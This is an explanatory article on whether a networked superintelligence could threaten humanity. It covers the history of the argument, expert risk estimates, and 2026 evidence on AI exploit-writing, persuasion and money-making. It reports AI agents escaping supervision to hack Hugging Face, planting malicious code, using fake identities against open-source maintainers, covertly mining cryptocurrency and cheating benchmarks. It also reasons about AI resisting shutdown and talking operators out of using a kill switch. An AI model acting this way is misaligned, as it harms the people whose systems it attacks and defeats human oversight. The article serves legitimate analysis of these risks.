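# Could a networked superintelligence threaten humanity, and could humans stop it?

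## The argument and where it came from

Superintelligence usually means an artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Since the mid-20th century, mathematicians, novelists and philosophers have warned that such a machine, with access to the world's communications, money and weapons, could destroy humanity or permanently overpower it, and that people might be unable to switch it off. No AI system in use in December 2026 fits this description, but several companies say they want to build one that does. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) lists Meta, Alibaba and the start-up Safe Superintelligence among them.

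The argument runs as a chain of five steps:

1. Someone builds a superintelligence.
2. The machine has, or gains, access to communications, money and weapons.
3. Its goals conflict with human survival, or with human control over it.
4. It acts on that conflict.
5. People fail to stop it.

To threaten humanity, an AI system needs both ability and a way to affect the outside world, such as a software tool or a person who follows its advice. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a system can excel at mathematics and still have little influence beyond the setting where people use it. Most of the present worry therefore concerns AI agents, which are AI models that use tools to take actions over many steps with little human direction. A rogue AI is a system that acts outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend. Loss of control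 is the broader term for any event in which an AI system operates outside human control, whether or not people can regain control.

A machine whose goals conflict with those of humans would still need a reason to attack. In many versions of the argument, that reason starts with a threat judgement, in which the machine concludes that humans are likely to stop it or defeat its goals. The next step is pre-emption, in which the machine attacks first because waiting would let humans attack it or shut it down. Whether a threat judgement would lead to pre-emption is one of the main disputes about the argument.

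The best-known proposal for stopping a dangerous machine is a kill switch, meaning any prepared way to halt an AI system quickly, from a software command to cutting the power. But an AI model consists of numbers, called weights, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run it, so a kill switch in one building won't stop a copy running in another.

### Extinction, collapse and disempowerment

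An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a collapse or loss of power from which humanity can never recover. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish these three outcomes, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Extinction means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains, so a disaster that killed billions would not count if anyone survived. People live in widely scattered places, and some depend very little on electricity or trade, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain how even the most isolated people would die. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have tried to trace how an AI might cause this. In an irreversible collapse, people survive but permanently lose the capacity to rebuild a viable civilisation. Centuries of hardship would not count if recovery remained possible, and recovery need not bring back today's governments or technology.

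Permanent disempowerment differs from the others. Humans survive, perhaps in comfort, but lose any real say over the future and any realistic way of getting it back. This could happen without an attack. Institutions might hand one decision after another to automated systems because the systems do the job better. Each transfer might be sensible at the time, but eventually nobody could reverse them.

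If an AI system blacked out a continent for a month, that would be strong evidence of dangerous ability but little evidence that AI could cause extinction. It would bear on irreversible collapse only if engineers could, for some reason, never restore the grid. Loss of control can also occur without catastrophe. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, operated outside human supervision and hacked into Hugging Face, a repository of AI models. Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech* cites the episode among the causes of the current alarm. It was a loss of control in the full sense of the term, but it was very far from any of the three endings.

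### From Butler to the present

The fear that machines will take control is older than the electronic computer. In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, then living in New Zealand, published a letter called "Darwin Among the Machines" in a Christchurch newspaper, as Taylor and Dorin recount, and he returned to the theme in his novel *Erewhon*. The mathematician Alan Turing took it up for a BBC radio discussion programme. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) expected that machine thinking, once started, would soon outstrip human powers. He wrote that the machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that people should expect them to take control at some stage, much as Butler had imagined. Turing's contribution was to argue that machines' ability to learn would lead to their taking power, but he did not explain how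 they would take it.

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication, came closer to describing a mechanism. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the belief that nothing can come out of a machine except what people have put in. His evidence was a draughts program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, using tactics the programmer had not foreseen. He also warned that if a machine handles incoming data faster than its operators can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off." In his example, a bottle factory instructed to maximise output makes so many unsaleable bottles that its owner is bankrupt before he discovers the mistake.

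His other example was war. Nobody can train a machine on a series of real nuclear wars, so its makers would have to use war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points in a way that destroys the country. Wiener's argument requires only a fast machine, an irrevocable action and a badly chosen purpose. The machine need not be cleverer than people in general, and Wiener thought the brain would stay ahead at some level of reasoning for a long time.

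I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, added the missing element, growth in ability. Good (1966) defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good called the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. From the beginning, the same reasoning has been used both to warn about such machines and to promote building them. Good also wrote that human survival depends on building one early, though people quote that sentence, reproduced in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, less often than the condition about control.

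Fiction added the network and the missiles. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) and its 1970 film adaptation, an American defence computer discovers its Soviet counterpart, the two link up, and together they hold humanity hostage with nuclear weapons. In *Terminator 2* (1991), a military system called Skynet learns at an accelerating rate and becomes self-aware. As Red Hot Cyber's *Over 10% Chance AI Could Wipe Out Humanity, Says Anthropic Researcher* (2026) retells the plot, Skynet disobeys an order to shut down and fires its missiles at Russia. These stories made the idea famous but also easier to dismiss. Their governments connect the computer to the arsenal at the outset, so the stories don't have to explain the second step of the chain. A serious argument has to show how a machine would get that far.

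Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, turned the scattered warnings into a systematic case in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that high intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very capable machine need not be wise or kind. He also argued that machines with very different final goals would pursue similar instrumental goals, meaning things such as money, power or staying switched on that help to achieve other goals. He added that a machine might cooperate while it is weak and stop once it is strong, and that it might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power large enough to overcome all opposition. A state could also hold such an advantage. Amadori and colleagues describe a school of thought, the "dominance doctrine", which expects the first country or company with superintelligence to gain this advantage and keep control of the superintelligence.

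Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares went furthest in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), predicting the catastrophe that Bostrom had described as a serious danger. *The Problem* (2024), a public statement by the organisation they work for, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, argues that human extinction is the expected result if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods. It reasons that progress will not halt at the human level, that such a system will very likely pursue goals, that those goals will very likely be wrong ones, and that wrong goals at that level of ability are lethal. Among its evidence for the first claim, MIRI cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that in three days went from knowing nothing about the board game Go to beating every human player. This example makes the claim look stronger than it is, because Go has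 fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can play it against itself millions of times. Wiener had already noted that war and business lack these features. MIRI holds that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert extinction.

The latest restatement of the argument comes from Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures. He has written about "self-sovereign" agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Unlike the computers in *Colossus*, which needed a government to give them missiles, these agents would start with an internet connection and an income.

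### Why consciousness and hatred drop out

The modern argument does not require a machine to become self-aware, as Skynet does before it turns on people. A program that chooses actions by scoring their expected results can do great harm without any feelings if the score omits something people care about. Sienicki and Sienicki write that such a program favours continuing to run whenever its expected score from running is higher than its expected score from accepting a shutdown.

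Suppose a system is scored only on whether a certain job gets done. The job has a 0.9 chance of getting done if the system keeps running, and a 0.2 chance if its operators switch it off, because somebody else may finish the work. The system would therefore score higher on average by staying on, and this doesn't depend on any fear of death. If the designers had counted an authorised shutdown as a complete success, switching off would have scored higher.

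The calculation describes an ideal chooser, and real AI models may not resemble one. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that training a model with rewards does not establish that it maximises those rewards in use, and that an incentive to resist shutdown does not make a model able to resist it. How far real systems acquire instrumental goals is an empirical question. The argument does not depend on whether the machine is conscious or resents its makers.

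Dropping hatred from the argument creates a problem that its defenders do not always acknowledge. If a superintelligence bears humans no ill will, it may have no reason to harm them and may simply ignore them. This indifference argument is a serious challenge to the third and fourth steps of the chain.

### How the steps combine

Because every step has to happen, the odds of the whole depend on all of them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that somebody gives an 80% chance to each of three things: that people build the machine, that it gets the access, and that it acts on a conflict of goals. The same person gives 50% to the conflict itself and 50% to a failure to stop the machine. Multiplying gives

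0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.128,

or about 13%. If any one of the figures halves, so does the total. If any one falls to zero, the strength of the other four makes no difference. A person can also think every step more likely than not and still arrive at a low total, since five steps at 60% each come to less than 8%.

This multiplication is valid only if each figure is the chance of that step given that the earlier ones have happened. People tend to estimate each step separately and multiply the results as if the steps were independent, but the same circumstances influence several of them. For example, there might be two equally likely futures. In one, companies race and cut corners, and there is a 90% chance of conflicting goals and a 90% chance that people fail to stop the machine. In the other, companies take great care, and both chances are 10%. Each chance averages 50% across the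 two futures, so treating them as independent gives a 25% chance of both failures. But the failures tend to occur together, and the chance of both is actually half of 0.81 plus half of 0.01, or 41%. With the other three steps unchanged, the total rises from 13% to 21%.

Dependence can lower the total too. A clumsy attempt by a weak system might frighten governments into precautions that defeat a stronger one later.

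Sienicki and Sienicki reject any universal formula that multiplies capability by access, autonomy and other factors. In their more modest accounting, the chance of an existential outcome is the sum of two terms. The first is the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe times the chance that humanity then fails to avoid all three endings. The second is the chance of reaching one of the endings without such a catastrophe. This second term covers gradual disempowerment, most of which the five-step chain misses. Sienicki and Sienicki put no numbers on any of these probabilities.

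### Who believes what in 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at its rival Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. His post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (the effort to make an AI system's goals match what people intend), replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. His estimate was about AI that has not been built yet, and he called the risk from existing models low, as Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* notes.

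Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies much of modern AI, told the BBC that a 10% chance of extinction was "a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance at about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026).

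Other estimates sound similar but are for different outcomes. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September, gave a 15% chance of a catastrophic loss of control over three years. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026) reports that figure along with his later remark that an AI takeover would be something like a coin flip if companies built as fast as they could and nobody intervened. By takeover he means that AI systems, rather than humans, decide what happens on Earth. He thinks most people could die in a takeover, but his definition does not require it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", a phrase that could cover many different outcomes.

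Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley and a prominent voice on AI safety. In the AFP article that Prothom Alo carried, he said a future AI system could spread new pathogens or talk people into nuclear war if it were out of control and found humans obstructing its goals. He does not fear this from current systems, and he thinks human misuse of AI is the greater risk for the next year or two.

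Surveys include researchers who don't make headlines, but they have their own problems. The research group AI Impacts polled AI researchers in December 2024 and released the results in September 2026. The median answer for the chance of extinction or permanent severe disempowerment was 10% and the mean was 18%, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, so a minority must have given very high figures. Only about a tenth of the researchers contacted took part, and those who were worried may well have been more likely to respond. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, about an earlier round of the poll, objected to how the question was framed. The question can also be simplified in retelling. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), MIRI's Aaron Scher gave the AI Impacts median as a 10% chance that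 the technology "kills us all", which leaves out disempowerment.

A larger poll, by a team at University College London, suggests that researchers are calmer. Of the 4,260 surveyed, 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI, while 9% saw more risks than benefits (Tech Brew, 2025). In response to an open-ended question about what worried them most, they did not put existential threat first, according to the team's account in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) describe a public debate dominated by a few powerful voices. However, the survey answers date from the summer of 2024, before reasoning models changed many people's expectations. The two polls are compatible, since a researcher can put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and still worry more about something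 more immediate.

Smaller polls show little agreement. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet questioned 50 Nordic researchers and experts. Three of them, mathematics professors in Gothenburg, put the risk of extinction or a comparable permanent loss of control before 2050 at 60 to 80%. Others thought the risk was low, and some thought too little is known to estimate it, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*.

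The critics also disagree among themselves. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers fears of an unstoppable takeover overblown and is more afraid of a few companies controlling everyone's information, TVW reports. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who regard AI as a "normal technology", dispute the first and last steps of the argument. They hold that superintelligence is somewhere between meaningless and impossible, and that controlling AI systems can be enough without aligning them, according to their opponents' summary in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety specialist now at the AI Now Institute, complains that people often discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence while concrete dangers, such as AI in nuclear operations, need rigorous testing, according to Mediafax's *De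 la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*. Others suspect a commercial motive, because saying that a product might end the world makes it sound powerful, and observers expected Anthropic to offer shares to the public soon when Hubinger's post appeared.

Hussein Abbass, a professor of computing at UNSW Canberra, calls the percentages "absolutely unscientific". He is right about the percentages, because there is no record of past superintelligences from which to work out a rate, and nobody has published a calculation that yields Hubinger's 10% or Irving's 50%. The figures reflect how worried some well-informed people are. Their worry deserves attention because several of them see models before the public does, but it is weak evidence about the size of the risk. Confident estimates near zero are also weak evidence. Abbass thinks the situation is still controllable, but he wants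 governments to regulate AI.

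## Communications: reaching computers and people

An AI system would reach money and weapons mostly through communications. Bank transfers, laboratory orders and military commands all pass through computers, and people can approve or carry out almost anything a program can't do itself. An AI system with internet access can send a message to almost any connected device or person, which gives it a way into other computers and a way to influence people who can act for it. But access alone doesn't give it control of anything, because most devices and people reject commands from strangers.

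### Getting into other computers

An intruder needs either a working password or a vulnerability, which is a flaw that lets an outsider make a program do something its makers did not intend. Many flaws do nothing worse than crash the program. To gain control through a flaw, the intruder needs an exploit, which is code or data built to take advantage of it. A successful exploit may give control of only one program on one computer. The intruder still has to gain wider rights on that computer, find a route to others, and keep its access through restarts, software updates and searches by the owners, and the attack can fail at any stage.

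*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents write exploits. Its 898 flaws came from real software: 520 from ordinary programs, 185 from the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and related browsers, and 193 from the core of the Linux operating system. For each flaw, the agent received the program's source code, a description of the problem and an input that triggered it. The agent then had two hours to build an attack that ran code with rights it should not have had. The researchers placed a secret value where only such an attack could reach it, and an AI judge checked that the agent had used the assigned flaw.

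Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws (17%), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120 (13%), and an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, on 15. These counts exclude the 69 times Mythos Preview and the 90 times GPT-5.5 reached the secret value through a flaw other than the assigned one. In a few of those cases, the agent had abandoned the assigned flaw as useless and searched for a new one.

In other respects, the test favoured the models. The researchers had switched off standard defences, such as loading a program at unpredictable places in memory. When they repeated the successful attacks with those defences on, Mythos Preview's total fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. The set contains no flaws in Windows, iOS or Android. As Anthropic notes, all 898 flaws already have fixes, so these attacks threaten only computers without the updates. The researchers had also turned off the safety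 filters that stop customers from using the models for hacking. With OpenAI's normal filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress on any task. However, such filters run on the developer's own service, so they would not restrain a copy of a model running elsewhere.

Scores rose quickly after May. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model, released in September 2026, scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, compared with 30.4% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 30.3% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports each model's best result at any effort setting, so these scores are only roughly comparable with the May figures. The models' training data may also have included old flaws. On a similar test called ExploitBench, GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, but it scored 39% on a version that OpenAI built from flaws of the previous three months. That is still a large advance over GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored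 5.5% on the newer flaws. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra's cyber ability as "Critical" on its own risk scale.

Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, ran a harder test in which it gave models a goal to reach on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, without pointing them to any flaw. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra met 86 of 226 goals and GPT-5.6 Sol met 34. GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used database system that let an attacker on the network run commands on the server. It met none of the goals in the most difficult group and did not succeed against any fully hardened target. OpenAI's announcement gives a more alarming account of separate expert tests, in which the model ran its own code inside hardened browsers. Irregular and OpenAI may mean different things by "hardened", since breaking into one part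 of a browser does not give control of the whole computer.

### Whole networks, and the ones with no connection

Breaking into one program is a small part of taking over an organisation. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", where an attack takes 32 steps from first survey to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. A later version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The same version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

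AISI also tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend by so much that AISI could no longer measure them properly, even with its longest tasks of up to 12 hours.

Both simulated networks are small, and the agent starts with a foothold inside. AISI says they also lack active defenders, defensive software and any penalty for setting off an alarm. On a real network, an intruder that sets off an alarm may be shut out before it can finish. In Irregular's tests of narrower skills, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on evading detection and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%, although the newer model was better at almost everything else. An AI would depend heavily on evasion to keep control of other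 people's computers.

Operators keep some military and industrial computers disconnected from outside networks, so a program cannot reach them over a network, however good it is at writing exploits. People can still carry malware in. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, probably entered an isolated plant on a USB stick. An AI system would therefore need human help to reach the best-protected targets.

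### Can defenders repair the flaws first?

The main objection is that defenders have AI too. They can search their own code for flaws before release, and they have legal access to the best models. OpenAI initially limited GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers, with wider defensive access to follow. Anthropic offers Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, only to invited organisations doing defensive work, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. When a software maker repairs a flaw, the repair removes it from every computer that installs the update. If searching becomes cheap enough, defenders might find most of the serious flaws in important programs before anyone uses them.

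But repairs take time. Somebody has to write a change that fixes the flaw without breaking the program, test it and release it, and then every owner has to install it. Owners of hospital or factory equipment may wait months because an update can stop the machines. Irregular withheld the technical details of the flaws that GPT-6 Astra found because some may still be present in systems in use.

AI may also be worse at repairing software than at attacking it, since finding a vulnerability and fixing it properly are different skills. Compagna (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 on 200 real tasks that involved fixing vulnerabilities. The model produced working code in 59.8% of them but secure code in only 19%. This is one model's result on a benchmark owned by a company that sells security tools, so it doesn't settle the matter.

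Defenders may be unable to use good tools when they need them. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to a freely available model on their own computers (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). Developers can fix this problem by giving trusted defenders fuller access in advance.

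Against AI systems like those of 2026, the objection is a good one for organisations that update quickly and watch their networks, but many do neither. It is weaker against a superintelligence, because defenders could match one only with an AI of similar ability, and they would have to be sure that this AI was on their side. They would have little reason for confidence if the rogue AI were a copy of the model that had checked everyone's code.

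### How far AI can change minds

The other use of a connection is to reach people. Influencing a person also happens in stages: the machine gets the person's attention, gains enough trust to continue, changes what the person believes, gets the person to act, and keeps the relationship going so that it can ask again. Researchers have measured the change in belief far better than the other stages.

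*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults conversed with AI models about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages for about nine minutes with a model instructed to argue for it, and then rated it again. On average, their opinions moved 9.4 points further toward the statement than those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinion by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed.

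Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point to AI's persuasiveness, though many people fear that AI will persuade by exploiting personal data. The amount of information mattered much more. Models told to use facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. In the most persuasive combinations, models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, about 30% of which were inaccurate. The inaccuracy seems to have been a by-product, since telling one model to invent information did not make it significantly more persuasive.

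Unlike these experiments, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled humans, in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. No individual human persuader had an estimated effect higher than the AI average.

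The models' advantage depended on speed. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the models wrote 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it lost its lead over debaters who had trained against it. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether they felt their partner had lied.

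Among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, though the human persuaders' effect had disappeared. One conversation therefore gives an AI system little lasting influence. Regular conversations might give it more, and hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week. The people in these experiments were also talking to strangers, and messages can be unusually persuasive within an existing relationship. Nobody has measured how much years of advice from a trusted AI system would influence people.

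### From an opinion to a dangerous act

People who are persuaded by an AI may still not act on what they now believe. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured actions directly. They had AI models talk to 14,779 British adults about real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, and counted people as signers only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website. Conversations of about seven minutes raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

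Of the set-ups, supplying facts about the issue changed opinions the most but increased signing the least, though still by 16.2 points. Most of the people whose behaviour changed already sympathised with the cause, so the models were getting supporters to act more than converting opponents.

AI also outperformed human experts at raising money. In the last of the 2026 experiments, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI instructed to explain what a donation achieves raised the average gift by 21 pence. Professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence, although their firm had spent seven years raising money for the charity. Hackenburg and colleagues detected no effect from either on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

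A 20-point effect on petition signing is very weak evidence about whether a machine could persuade people to sabotage a power station or release a pathogen. Signing a petition takes a minute and is legal, whereas these acts could get a person imprisoned or killed, would horrify most people, and usually take long preparation with many chances to reconsider. No ethical experiment could test whether people can be persuaded to do them. If the pattern among sympathisers holds, a machine would do better to look for people who already want to cause harm than to convert people who don't.

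A machine that can write to millions of people needs to persuade only a few of them. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in 100,000 would agree to a dangerous request. A machine that messaged ten million people would then find 100 helpers. But if one person in 1,000 reported the request to the police, there would also be 10,000 reports, so mass recruitment of willing accomplices would be very hard to keep secret. Platforms also use identity checks and other barriers that limit whom a machine can reach, and Hackenburg and colleagues expect these to grow stricter as AI improves.

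A machine could avoid much of this difficulty by deceiving its helpers, because the request would not seem dangerous to them. A courier who delivers a parcel or a technician who installs a device may see only an ordinary job, and a machine that had money could pay them as any employer would. Deception works less well when the task looks suspicious, or when somebody checks who the customer is and what the goods are for.

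In tests, AI agents have already tried to use unwitting people. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that Claude Mythos 5 had attempted to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that AISI had given the models internet access and disabled the filters against hacking. iTnews adds that these conditions do not match how customers use Mythos 5. In separate simulations, *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* (Socket) reports that GPT-6 Astra created fake identities and attempted similar attacks on the people who maintain open-source projects. Many other programs may include these maintainers' code, so one who accepts a helpful-looking change could unknowingly help an AI system break into thousands of computers.

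### Hinton and the people at the switch

A superintelligence could more easily persuade people not to use a kill switch than to commit sabotage, because they would only have to do nothing. In September 2026 Senator John Kennedy tried to rush a bill through the US Senate that would have required kill switches for AI systems, but a fellow Republican, Rand Paul, blocked it, according to The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton told CNN that week that he did not think a kill switch would work in the long run. Business Today quotes him as saying that a superintelligence would be much better than people at persuasion, so it could talk those in charge of the switch out of using it. He already held this view in 2023, when he said that AI systems would learn how to manipulate people from all the novels ever written and from Machiavelli,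 according to Fortune (2024).

The experiments support part of his claim. AI systems well short of superintelligence already persuade better in text than skilled human debaters, and the people they talk to cannot reliably tell which claims are false. The effect is strongest right after the conversation and fades over months, but the fading would not help much here, because an operator who hesitates for an hour might give a machine all the time it needs. The operator may also be under pressure not to act, since a shutdown could halt hospitals or cost a company billions. In that situation, a machine would only have to strengthen the operator's existing doubts.

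However, an average shift of 13 points on a 100-point scale falls far short of control over what a particular person does. The participants were ordinary people discussing public policy, with no duty to resist and no warning that the other side might be dangerous. An operator could follow written instructions to shut the system down when certain alarms sound, whatever it says. AI's advantage over debaters also disappeared when it had to write at human length and speed. A rule against conversing with the system during an emergency would remove its opportunity to persuade operators.

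A machine's chance of talking its way out of a shutdown also depends on how many operators must agree to it. Suppose there are five operators who decide independently, and the machine has a 50% chance of persuading each one not to shut it down. If any operator can act alone, the machine has to persuade all five, and its chance is about 3% (0.5⁵). If all five must agree to the shutdown, it needs to persuade only one, and its chance is about 97%. Real operators talk to each other and may find the same argument convincing, which would raise the first figure and lower the second.

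Hinton would presumably reply that a superintelligence would be far more persuasive than anything tested so far. Nobody can rule that out, because the experiments measured how persuasive AI already is without establishing a limit. The evidence on whether AI will become much more persuasive is mixed. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in 2025 that using ten times as much computing power in training would add only 1.6 points of persuasion, less than the 3.5-point difference between two versions of the same OpenAI model with different later training. They also cite communication theories under which people can be persuaded only so far, however good the argument.

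Hinton's prediction is therefore plausible for operators who consult the machine every day, trust its advice and have freedom to decide, but he has not shown that it holds for operators who follow a fixed rule and have no contact with the machine. A superintelligence might instead try to persuade other people, such as the manager who writes the rule or the politicians who decide whether to require a switch, and it could start long before any emergency. The News International reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said his company is developing automatic shut-off systems. An automatic system cannot be persuaded to leave the machine running, but it is software, so a machine that can break into computers might be able to disable it.

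## Money: earning, stealing and spending

A machine that couldn't persuade people to help it might pay them instead. With money, it could rent computers, buy equipment and hire people without using force, and most sellers don't ask why a customer wants something. But it would have to get the money, keep it where nobody could take it, and find sellers who would accept it.

### Earning an income

An AI agent doesn't need a body to write software, trade or sell goods online, but early attempts to let one run a business went badly. In 2025 Anthropic put its Claude model in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office. Claude chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers by message, while people from Andon Labs, a testing company, filled the shelves. Claude sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, gave discounts to people who asked, and for a time told customers to pay into an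 account that did not exist. In about a month the value of the business fell from roughly $1,000 to under $800. A later version with newer models and stricter procedures mostly avoided selling at a loss. But when the Wall Street Journal tried a similar AI-run shop that December, reporters persuaded the AI to give stock away.

A trading bot based on Claude Sonnet 4 was up slightly over 2% nearly two months into a $100,000 experiment in 2025, less than the American share index it was compared with, according to Protos' *Scammers using AI tools to steal crypto via deepfakes and wallet drainers*. An agent called Terminal of Truths gained more from publicity. Somebody gave it some of a joke cryptocurrency, and it promoted the currency until its holding was worth over $1 million, according to *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025). The paper also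 describes an agent at Alibaba that, without being told to, opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency, which means earning coins by doing computing work for the currency's network.

These models are well behind those of late 2026, and a machine that outperformed people at most mental work could presumably find customers. Getting paid would be harder, because many customers want a contract with a named person or company and a bank account to send the money to.

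### Stealing from smart contracts

Cryptocurrency is digital money. The record of who owns it, called a blockchain, is kept on many computers instead of at a bank. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out automatically when set conditions are met. Anyone can inspect the program, and no employee has to approve a withdrawal, so a flaw can let a stranger take the money. In November 2025 a thief used a rounding error to take over $120 million from Balancer, a currency-trading service. *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* (2026) cites a security firm that reported signs that an AI assistant had helped the thief.

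In a 2025 project with Anthropic, Xiao, Killian and colleagues gave AI agents copies of 405 smart contracts that real thieves had robbed. Each agent had an hour to write an attack that made a profit on a simulated blockchain. Together, ten models robbed 207 of the contracts, taking $550 million in simulated money, but they may have learned about the older thefts in training. The three best models took up to $4.6 million from contracts robbed after their training data ended, with 92% of that coming from two contracts.

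The researchers then tried two models on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws, and the models found two new flaws worth $3,694 in total. Running GPT-5 on the whole set cost $3,476, which left a profit of $218. Other people were also looking for flaws. A well-meaning hacker rescued the money from one contract. Four days after the agent found the flaw in the other, a thief took about $1,000 from it. An AI that relied on such thefts for money would have to keep finding flaws before its rivals did.

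Later tests give conflicting results on how close agents are to doing this reliably. On EVMbench, a test that OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released in February 2026, the best agent exploited 72% of the flaws, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) argues that models may have seen most of those flaws in training. It instead tested agents on 22 thefts that took place after the models' release. The best agent detected 65% of the flaws, but none of 110 attempts ended in a profitable theft. Agents can also score well by cheating. In an experiment described in a16z crypto's *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?*, one agent succeeded in 10 of 20 cases, but the researchers found that it had looked up the real thieves' transactions.

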